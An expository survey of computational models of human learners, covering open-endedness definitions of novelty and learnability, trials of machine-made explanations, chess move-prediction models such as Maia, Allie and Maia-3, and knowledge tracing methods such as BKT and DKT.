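# Computational models of human learners for judging whether people can learn from machine-made artifacts

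## What it means for an observer to be able to learn from an artifact

A computational model of a human learner is a program that predicts what a person would do on a task, or how their performance would change with experience. Tutoring software has long used such models to choose a pupil's next exercise. A newer use is to judge whether people can learn from *artifacts*, which are things machines produce that people might want to study, such as game strategies, game levels, proofs and explanations. For example, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the world's best players with moves that professionals would rarely have played, and human players improved by studying those moves.

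Recruiting people to study an artifact and testing them afterwards takes days or weeks, and a machine can produce thousands of artifacts in that time. An alternative is to score the artifacts using a *stand-in*, a computational model of the human observer, and keep those that a person could probably learn from. How well this works depends on how "could learn from" is defined and on whether the scores match the results of testing real people.

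### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction to define when a system is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing interesting things. The definition is relative to an observer, which is whoever or whatever watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict the next ones. A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable for that observer.

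The observer holds a statistical model and updates it with each new artifact. Write ℓ(t,T) for the loss, the size of the error when an observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts artifact T. E stands for the average over any randomness in the system. The two conditions are:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

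So if the observer stops learning at some point, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. And for any one artifact, having seen more of its predecessors always makes it easier to predict. A small table of invented losses satisfies both conditions as far as it goes:

| Artifacts seen (t) | Loss on artifact 2 | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
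| 2 | – | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | – | – | 2 |

Losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability. Four artifacts can illustrate novelty but not establish it, because the condition requires losses along a row to keep rising in the long run, though not at every step. Along the diagonal, the observer's error on the *next* artifact goes 1, 1.5, 2, so someone who recorded only those errors would conclude that the observer was getting worse. The learning is visible only when losses on the same artifact are compared after different amounts of experience.

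An earlier definition had no learnability condition. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, called a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something new from the observer's perspective. They conceded that, by this definition, counting to ever larger numbers would be open-ended to a naive observer. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended systems, kept both 2024 conditions. They wrote the observer as an explicit function that turns a history of artifacts into a predictive state, which makes it easy to see where a program could replace a person.

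### The same artifacts in front of different observers

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. For a student of aerospace engineering they are novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien could analyse them perfectly well but would find nothing new. The paper adds two cases about television: a set that shows uniform random noise, and a noisy set whose channel someone keeps switching to an arbitrary new distribution. Changing the numbers in the table gives all five cases:

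| Observer and system | ℓ(1,2) | ℓ(1,3) | ℓ(1,4) | ℓ(2,3) | ℓ(2,4) | ℓ(3,4) | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, aircraft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mouse, aircraft | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | yes | no |
| Alien, aircraft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| Student, fixed noise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | no | yes |
| Student, switched channels | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes | no |

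With fixed noise, the student gradually learns that every value is equally likely, and its error falls to a floor set by the noise. No later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one, so the novelty condition fails. Once the error reaches the floor, it stops falling, so the strict inequality for learnability fails too. Learnability would fail in the same way for an alien that already knew everything about aircraft. With switched channels, earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so experience doesn't help the student predict it.

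The mouse and the switched television produce the same pattern of losses for different reasons. The aircraft designs have plenty of structure, but the mouse cannot learn it, while the sequence of channels has no structure for anyone to learn. So when a single model stands in for a human learner, a bad score may mean either that the artifact has no structure to learn or that the model cannot learn the structure it has.

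*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on the observer mathematically. A strong pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks random to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the secret seed. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss, so data that the model never gets better at predicting scores close to zero, however complicated it is. As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate measures how much a particular learner took in, but not whether any of it is useful for a given task.

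### What limits the observer

Hughes and colleagues' definition accounts for interestingness implicitly, through the loss function, which determines which features of an artifact count. Their example is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers, ignores the fonts and pays close attention to a new method that gets better results. A Go player could try to predict the next move or only the winner, and that choice would affect how learnable the same games looked. The paper also says that the observer must choose the loss function without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could throw the artifacts away, invent others and declare those novel and learnable.

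What an observer can learn also depends on its memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity will find them novel and learnable for a while, but will eventually start to forget the earlier ones. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, and having read more articles no longer helps. Hughes and colleagues also give each observer a time horizon, and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions of novelty and learnability up to that horizon. They estimate a horizon of about one month of training for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, because the novelty of its behaviour then begins to level off.

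Real people have off days, so their errors will not fall with every additional artifact. The paper's appendix defines learnability more loosely, requiring only that the loss be unlikely to rise with more experience. This is the version one could hope to check on human data. Novelty and learnability also depend heavily on which human is observing. In the appendix's example, the play of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, becomes novel to an average player earlier in training than to an expert. At some point the average player can no longer learn from it, because they cannot work out how to use such an unusual style.

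Hughes and colleagues then suggest putting a *proxy observer* inside the system to guide it towards content that the true observer outside, usually a human, would find novel and learnable. Older systems used simple signals for this, such as an agent's error in predicting reward. The paper proposes using foundation models, large models trained on broad human data, because they have learned some of what people find interesting. A filter that keeps only the AlphaZero chess concepts that a second network can learn is also a proxy observer. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which language models supplied rewards to agents or chose training tasks by how interesting they were, but this doesn't establish how well a proxy's judgments match what people learn.

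Two suggested ways to assess a system are to use a language model as a judge and to use an online learning algorithm. The language model produces a judgment about learnability, while the algorithm learns from the artifacts themselves, so one can measure how much it learns.

### From prediction to a before-and-after score

Better prediction does not always lead to better performance. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without learning anything that improves its results. They propose counting only the information an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. For example, suppose ten slot machines each pay a fixed, unknown amount between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals one machine's payout to infinitely many decimal places, which is technically an infinite amount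 of information. Yet specifying which machine to play takes at most log 10, or about 2.3, nats (a nat is roughly 1.4 bits).

Their objection concerns the learning agent, but it also applies to a human spectator, who might become good at predicting AlphaGo's next move without winning more games. Hughes and colleagues use both ideas of learning. Their inequality is about prediction, but their evidence that AlphaGo is learnable is that people who learn from its play can raise their win rate against it.

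For scoring artifacts, it is safer to measure the performance that matters. A usable score is:

**learnability = expected performance on unseen cases after exposure − expected performance before exposure**

If a player finds the best move in 40% of new positions before studying a strategy and in 55% afterwards, the strategy scores 15 points. The positions must be new because the player could otherwise improve by memorizing the demonstrated ones without learning the strategy. When the exposure is a lesson that uses chosen examples to teach one strategy or concept, the same difference measures *teachability*.

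In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner improves its own predictions from data, and a strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people what it has learned, so that their performance measurably improves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this last criterion as a central objective for AI systems that do science, because it makes the quality of an explanation testable.

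In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), a student, either human or machine, sees a teacher model's predictions on n examples, with or without explanations, and then tries to reproduce the teacher's predictions on test cases. The value of the explanations is how much they increase the student's agreement with the teacher. That value depends on who the student is, how the student learns and how large n is. Because it measures only agreement, a student isn't penalized for reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

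People also improve through practice alone, and a simple before-and-after difference includes that improvement. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues dealt with this by comparing people who studied a machine's explanation with people who studied only the examples. Their measure is the first group's accuracy on new material minus the second group's, so a negative value means the explanation did harm.

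They tested it with the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses. A player wins by holding three territories on one island or three pieces of one resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into explanations made of text and pictures. Participants answered 15 questions, trained on 9 positions and then answered 15 more. Of 90 people recruited online, the main analysis kept 58 with middling initial scores, 29 who saw the explanations and 29 who did not. On positions winnable in two moves, those who had seen explanations did better afterwards than those who had not (p = 0.028). On positions winnable in three moves, the explanations made people worse (p = 0.005). The explanations had no detectable benefit on positions winnable in one move.

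Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", meaning that a rule helps if it is short enough to absorb and takes less mental work to apply than solving the problem directly. The three-move rule has seven clauses, and participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested limits of about two clauses for the online group and four for a small group of students. This explanation is less secure than the finding of harm, because the limits come from the same participants whose scores it is meant to explain, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

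### Difficulty, legibility and the feeling of understanding

It is easy to measure difficulty by mistake when trying to measure learnability. *Difficulty* is how likely a learner is to fail a task now, before any further learning. A newcomer might score 20% on each of two quizzes, one whose answers all follow a simple rule that three worked examples reveal, and one whose answers are all drawn at random. The quizzes are equally difficult at first, but after some examples the newcomer scores close to 100% on new questions from the rule-based quiz and still 20% on new questions from the random one.

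*Legibility* is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer an agent's goal from its unfinished behaviour. AlphaGo's goal is highly legible, because everyone who watches it knows from the first stone that it is playing to win. A beginner may still learn nothing from a particular move.

People's feeling of having understood can be a misleading measure of learning, though it is perhaps the most tempting substitute for a test because one can get it by asking. *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions* (Yan, Bjork and Bjork, 2016) examines how people learn categories from examples. They usually learn better when examples from different categories are mixed than when they see one category at a time, but they tend to believe the opposite, even after mixing has improved their own results. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of instructional research, concludes that performance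 during practice is also often an unreliable index of lasting learning. A before-and-after comparison is therefore more informative if the second test comes after a delay.

Language models can also misjudge whether people will learn from an explanation. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to write explanations of a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Three language models, two of which had written some of the explanations, rated them above the hand-crafted templates from earlier studies. The researchers then recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144. They found no significant difference between self-learning, the generated explanations and short texts by experts in any of three problem domains. An exploratory analysis found that the experts' texts benefited participants who had started well.

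This is good evidence against taking a judge's rating as a measure of learning, but groups of 40 to 62 people could miss a small effect. The judges also compared the generated explanations with templates and the output of a directly prompted model, while the trial compared them with the experts' text, which the judges had used as a reference answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

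### Snapshot models and learning models

Computational stand-ins for people are either *snapshot models* or *learning models*, and only learning models address learnability directly. A snapshot model predicts what a person would do now, such as the move a club player will make in a given chess position. A learning model predicts how a person's knowledge or behaviour changes with experience, such as how the same player would move after working through twenty annotated games.

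A snapshot model covers only one row of the table of losses. One row is enough to estimate difficulty or to find moves that would surprise a player of a certain strength, but learnability is a difference between rows, so it can't be measured from a single snapshot.

A series of snapshots at rising skill levels is more informative than a single snapshot, but it still doesn't predict learning. Models of chess players rated 1200 and 1400 may show that the stronger group finds a certain sacrifice that the weaker group misses. They don't show which artifact, if any, would take a person from one level to the other, or how long that would take. A learning model does predict this, but it can be badly wrong if it learns faster than people do or in a different order. Checking its predictions requires records of the same people before and after they encounter the artifact.

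Both kinds of model often describe skill and difficulty with the same logistic curve. If θ is a person's skill and b the difficulty of a task, then

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))**

When skill equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One unit of extra skill raises it to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

*Item response theory*, a family of models that test designers use, applies this curve to exams. The designers estimate a θ for each person and a b for each question from a record of who answered which questions correctly. The formula above is the simplest form, the Rasch model, and richer forms add a parameter for how sharply a question separates strong from weak candidates. *Elo ratings*, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, replace the question's difficulty with an opponent's skill. In the common logistic form, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating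 − own rating)/400)), so a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%. This is the same curve in different units, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 Elo points.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K scales the change. With K = 20, a player who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 15 points, because their expected score was 0.24. Chess sites can rate puzzles the same way, by treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle.

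The curve also means that a before-and-after score can understate how much a strong learner has learned. If a lesson adds half a unit of skill to each of two learners, one who starts at 50% rises by 12 percentage points, while one who starts at 90% rises by less than 4. Ai and colleagues met a version of this problem in their 2020 trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, where they thought that adults already knew the game too well to have much room to improve.

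Item response theory in its basic form assumes that each person's skill stays constant during a test. Elo ratings change over time, but the update formula doesn't include what the player has studied, so a 100-point gain from studying AlphaGo's games looks the same as one from working with a good coach.

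## Predicting the moves a person of a given skill would play

Many of the most detailed snapshot models are of chess players, because chess websites have recorded more than a billion games, including every move and both players' ratings. These models predict what a person with a given rating would play in a given position. Researchers usually judge them by *move-matching accuracy*, the share of recorded positions in which the model's top prediction is the move the human played.

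### Weakened engines and weak players

A chess engine weakened to imitate a club player could win about as often as the player does while choosing quite different moves. Chess sites weaken Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. Ordinary players can beat the weakened versions, but this is evidence only of how often the engine wins, not of how closely its moves match a person's.

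McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well the chess engine Stockfish predicts human moves, using 15 versions limited to search depths from 1 to 15. For each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, they drew 10,000 games from Lichess, a free chess site. They discarded the first ten plies of each game (five moves by each player), because people memorize openings, and also discarded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band. The Stockfish versions matched the human move in 33–41% of them, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deeper versions were also the best predictors at almost every rating, so the strongest version is usually the best choice for predicting even a weak player's moves, though it plays far better than that player.

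They also tested Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero that learns by playing against itself, using versions from earlier in its training as weaker players. The best version matched 46% of human moves, but each version's accuracy varied little with the players' ratings. One mid-strength version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

A likely reason is that people and weakened engines make different kinds of mistakes. An engine limited to four plies finds every tactic within four plies and none beyond. A beginner may overlook a piece that is free to take and then find a familiar checkmate several moves deep.

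### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's alternative, Maia, uses much the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but trains it to predict the move a person made rather than the best move. Maia has nine separate networks, one per rating band, each trained on 12 million games between players in that band. Each network takes the position and the preceding 12 plies, assigns a probability to each possible move, and predicts the most probable one.

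Maia doesn't search through continuations. Search is essential to AlphaZero's strength, but even ten simulated continuations lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including the preceding moves raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

| Model | Rating band it predicts best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
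| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Strongest Leela tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Each Maia network was most accurate near its own rating band, and its accuracy declined steadily on both sides. Neither family of engines showed this pattern. Maia's lowest accuracy within the nine bands was still about 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Above 1900, Maia's accuracy fell and its lead over the strong engines began to narrow.

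The nine networks are also quite similar to one another. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, despite the 800-point gap in rating. Much of Maia's improvement over the engines must therefore come from habits that club players share.

### Skill as an input to one network

The nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions can change erratically from one rating to the next. The 1300 network may choose the right move, the 1400 network may blunder, and the 1500 network may be right again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

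Maia-2 first turns the board into a stack of 8×8 grids, each of which records some learned feature of the position. It then combines the grids using attention, an operation that gives some inputs more weight than others. The weights depend on a set of numbers called the query, and this is where skill comes in. Each of 12 rating categories has its own learned list of numbers. If a is the list for the player to move and o the list for the opponent, the query Q becomes

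**Q\* = Q + (a ⊕ o)W**

where ⊕ joins the two lists end to end and W is a learned matrix. The same position therefore produces different weights, and possibly a different move, at 1100 and at 1500.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the predictions were coherent across ratings. They called a position *monotonic* if the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating, and *transitional* if the model's first choice was wrong up to some rating and right from there on. With Maia-2, 27% of the sampled positions were monotonic and 22% were transitional, compared with 1% and 17% with the original Maia. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

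This helps anyone comparing skill levels, because fewer of the differences will be noise from separate training runs. But the test measures only how smooth the predictions are, not whether they match how often players at each rating found the correct move. Those real frequencies may not rise with every step up in rating.

Maia-2 uses only the current position, on the grounds that earlier moves have little effect. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), uses the sequence of moves in the game. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it processes moves as a language model processes words. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

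Allie also reintroduces search, and searches more when it predicts that a person would think longer. If a person would think for t seconds, Allie simulates about c × t continuations, where c is a constant that makes the average 50. Critical positions therefore get more search than obvious recaptures. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 blitz games (a few minutes per player) against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version that varies its search differed in strength from its opponents by 49 Elo points on average. That is impressive for a sparring partner, but it measures only winning and losing, and weakened engines can also be tuned to match their opponents' strength. Search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

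Maia-3 is the newest of these models. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, represent the board as 64 squares and let the attention between squares adapt to the way pieces move. They took from Allie the idea of interpolating ratings. Instead of separate categories, the network learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for a player rated k:

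**e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000**

Interpolation represents a player rated 1100 as 78% weak and 22% strong, and a player rated 1500 as 70% weak and 30% strong. It gives players rated 2050 and 2650 different inputs, whereas Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 in one category.

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had assembled to test Allie:

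| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | no |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million | no |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | 175 billion | no |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | no |
| Maia, using the nearest band | 51.6% | 92 million in total | no |

Some of Maia-2's deficit comes from not seeing earlier positions. A small version of Maia-3 scored 54.0% with only the current position and 55.4% with the previous seven as well, but giving it the previous 31 brought no further gain. Tang and colleagues also describe training Maia-2 on slower "rapid" games, whereas this test uses blitz games.

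The test set comes entirely from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, so it doesn't show how well the models predict people who have time to think. It excludes openings and moves made in time trouble. (Zhang and colleagues describe dropping the first 5 moves and Monroe and colleagues the first 10, which may be the same cut, counted as 5 moves by each player or 10 in total.) Very strong and very weak players are scarce, and only 205 positions come from players rated above 2850. Every position also arose in a game between people, but a machine's strategy may be worth studying because it leads to positions people don't usually reach, so Maia's behaviour in unfamiliar positions needs separate tests.

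### What accuracy means when players disagree

An accuracy of 57% is better than it sounds, because no model could reach 100%. Suppose 100 players rated 1500 face the same position, and 50 castle, 30 take a pawn and 20 retreat a knight. A model that receives only the position and the rating must give the same first choice every time, so its best choice is castling, which is right half the time.

Accuracy also ignores most of the prediction. Four models might assign these probabilities:

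| Castle / take pawn / retreat knight | Accuracy | Average log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 50% | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 34% / 33% / 33% | 50% | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 50% | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 30% | 1.13 | 3.1 |

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move the person played. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty. The first model reproduces the players' behaviour exactly, but has the same accuracy as the third, which is badly overconfident. The fourth has the lowest accuracy because it reverses the order of the two most popular moves, but its probabilities are much closer than the third model's to how often players chose each move.

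These differences matter when the model stands in for an observer. If a machine retreats the knight, the first model implies that one player in five would have done the same, while the third implies only one in twenty. Anyone who used the third model to find moves that surprise club players would pick out many moves that don't. Tang and colleagues do report perplexity, which fell from 4.67 for the best original Maia network to 4.07 for Maia-2. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the field's reliance on accuracy because accuracy misses the natural variability of human decisions.

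An opponent that chose moves at random according to the first model's probabilities would be more realistic than one that castled every time, but its moves would match the recorded ones less often, in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of cases. So a more realistic player can have a lower move-matching accuracy.

The ceiling on accuracy for a whole test set is the average, over its positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move. If 50% of players chose the most popular move in half the positions, and the other half were recaptures that 95% of players make, the ceiling would be 72.5%. Nobody can calculate the ceiling directly for real games, because most middlegame positions occur only once. The positions that hundreds of people have faced are mostly openings, which the tests exclude.

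Monroe and colleagues infer from Maia-3's results that it is close to the ceiling for weak and average players, where accuracy levels off at around 50%. Larger networks improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. The researchers suggest that weak play is simple but inconsistent, leaving little for a better model to find, while strong play is consistent but hard to work out. This is plausible, but a plateau in one family of models doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible. The ceiling also depends on the information given to the model about the player. Adding earlier positions helped most at low ratings, perhaps because a player's previous moves reveal something about how they play.

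### Individual players, and Go

The 50/30/20 split could mean that each of the 100 players has a fixed preference, in which case a model that recognized the player could predict every move. But if each player chooses at random in those proportions, knowing who is playing wouldn't help. Tang and colleagues point out that even one person won't always make the same choice in the same position, so knowing the player must help somewhat, but not enough to predict every move.

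Fine-tuning the original Maia on one player's games, which means continuing its training on them, makes it 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting that player's moves but needs at least 5,000 games, according to Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on 1,000 games made predictions worse. Its own method, Maia4All, needs only 20 games. It first adapts Maia-2 to a pool of "prototype" players who have about 2,500 games each. A second network then matches a new player to the prototypes to get a starting description of that player, and a few more rounds of training adjust the description to the player's own games. With 20 games, or about 800 positions, accuracy on new players rose by a little over 1.9 points.

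Matilda, Carlson's model, is mainly for players above 2500. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities, and a small trained network uses those evaluations to adjust the probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Adding a vector for each player's style raised it by only another 0.2 points. The gain from the engine was greatest where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the player avoided it, which suggests that elite players were calculating. Matilda uses no engine evaluations below 2500, so its results don't show whether they would help predict club players' moves.

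Carlson also found that, before filtering, 76–98% of the positions in the 3000+ sets came from accounts that Lichess labels as bots or had flagged for breaking its rules. Almost none of the club-level positions did. A model trained on the unfiltered 3000+ games would therefore learn largely from engine moves.

KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, has a similar network that predicts the moves of human players of a chosen strength and historical era. KataGo can blend these predictions into its search to play in a human style. Carlson used the network in place of Maia-3 and found the same general pattern of gains. The era setting would help researchers study how Go changed after AlphaGo, because they could compare the moves that equally strong players of different periods prefer.

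### Scoring a machine by its weaker partner

Researchers can also use a move predictor to score a machine agent's play. Chess players often copy an engine's recommended move and then find they can't follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tests for this problem by treating a strong agent's moves as compatible with a weaker player if that player can take over and still do well. The weaker player in the test was the move predictor Maia 1100.

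They used two team formats, each with a strong agent and a Maia on both sides:

- **Stochastic Tag Team:** before every move, a fair coin decides whether the strong agent or its Maia partner plays it. They can't consult each other.
- **Hand and Brain:** the strong agent names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The opposing team's strong agent was always Leela, at roughly 3050 Elo. Hamade and colleagues built three agents to compete against it. *Tree* searches through continuations using Maia's own predictions and evaluations. *Expector* contains models of the other players. In the tag-team format, it considers all four outcomes of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In Hand and Brain, it names the piece with the best expected result, given how Maia is likely to move it. *Attuned* is Leela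 trained further on 10,000 games in the team format.

The score is the win share, (wins + ½ × draws) / games, so 50% means that the teams are equal:

| Strong agent | Tag team with Maia, against Leela with Maia | Hand and Brain, against Leela with Maia | Alone against Leela, tag-team version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
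| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 55.0% for Expector and 56.0% for Attuned in Hand and Brain, so their order is uncertain.)

All three agents lose heavily to Leela in ordinary chess and beat it when each side has a weak partner. The last row rules out the explanation that any weaker agent would do better with Maia as a partner. In the tag-team games, Expector's own moves lost slightly more win probability than Leela's, an average of 1.37 points per move against 1.16. But Expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

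Some of that gap came from positions in which the opposing Maia was likely to blunder, rather than from help to the partner. A version of Expector that aimed only to cause such errors scored 62.5%, and one that aimed only to help its partner scored 57.0%. In Hand and Brain, Tree had the highest score although its choice of piece made its own partner's moves slightly worse on average. A high win share therefore doesn't show that a weak player could follow the agent's ideas. The quality of the partner's play after the agent's moves is a better measure of that than the result of the game.

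The results also depend on the partner being like Maia. Hamade and colleagues paired Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, while Expector still made its internal predictions with the generic Maia nearest in rating. The median score fell to 53.3%, though Expector was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. When they replaced the partner with Stockfish weakened to Maia 1100's strength, the agents designed for Maia lost with a score of 44%. An agent designed for a weakened engine would presumably also be a poor partner for a person, but the study had no human players, so it doesn't show how well any of these agents would work with a person.

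### Two ratings describe two groups

Maia-2 was trained on positions labelled with players' ratings, with nothing linking one person's earlier games to their later ones. It therefore captures how players at different ratings differ, although Tang and colleagues say it "directly captures how people improve". If the model predicts a sacrifice for 1500-rated players but not for 1100-rated ones, players may learn it as they improve. Or the people who reach 1500 may always have been able to see it, while those who couldn't gave up or stayed at 1100. Lichess also starts new players at 1500, so some of the games labelled 1500 may come from people whose ratings haven't settled yet.

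A network set to a low skill level may still have the knowledge of stronger players and only be predicting weaker moves. It also has no input for what a player has studied, so it can't predict how an 1100-rated player would play after working through ten of AlphaZero's games.

Maia 1100 plays thousands of games beside Expector without getting better at chess. A move predictor can therefore supply only the performance before exposure in the before-and-after score for learnability.

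## Estimating what a learner knows from a record of answers

*Knowledge tracing* is the task of estimating what a learner knows over time from a record of right and wrong answers. Tutoring software uses it to decide when a pupil is ready for the next topic. A knowledge tracer, unlike Maia, is a learning model, so in principle it can supply both the before and after scores.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

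The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes its use in software that taught the programming language Lisp. The tutor divided programming into several hundred small rules, such as how to extract an item from a simple list. It estimated the probability that the student had learned each rule, and set extra exercises until every estimate for the current section of the course reached 0.95.

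BKT assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Each skill has four parameters:

- **Initial knowledge (L₀):** the chance that the student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- **Learning (T):** the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one exercise.
- **Slip (S):** the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly.
- **Guess (G):** the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly.

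If L is the current estimate that the student knows the skill, the chance of a correct answer is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G. Once the answer arrives, Bayes' rule revises the estimate to L′:

- **After a correct answer:** L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- **After a wrong answer:** L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The learning step then allows for the chance that the exercise taught the skill:

**new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T**

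Suppose L is 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. The chance of a correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the two possible updates are:

| Answer | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66 | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.69 |
| Wrong | 0.03 / 0.59 = 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.15 |

Most of the rise from 0.3 to 0.69 comes from the correct answer, which is evidence that the student probably knew the skill already. Only the last 0.03 comes from the learning step.

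Developers fit the parameters to past students' answers, usually with one set of values per skill for all students. The original model leaves out forgetting, but later versions add a chance of losing a skill between exercises. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that includes this option and reports how uncertain each parameter is.

### Deep knowledge tracing and its rivals

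Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces BKT's four parameters with a recurrent neural network. The network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, that summarizes what came before. At each step, DKT takes in which question the student attempted and whether the answer was right, then predicts the probability that the student would answer each question in the bank correctly. One network covers all the skills, so mistakes with fractions can lower its predictions for percentages, while BKT treats each skill separately. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), the disadvantage of DKT is that one can't read a student's level of mastery from the hidden state.

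Several later models, including SAKT, SAINT and AKT, use attention to give more weight to the past answers most relevant to the next question.

Piech and colleagues reported that DKT substantially outperformed BKT, but later work has narrowed the gap. Pradhan and colleagues cite comparisons in which it shrinks on several datasets once BKT allows forgetting. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* adds question difficulty and student ability to BKT. The extended model's AUC was within 0.04 of the best models' on seven of eight datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) found that DKT could predict better with a simpler output stage. *Back to the Basics* (2016) claims that extensions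 of item response theory outperform neural networks.

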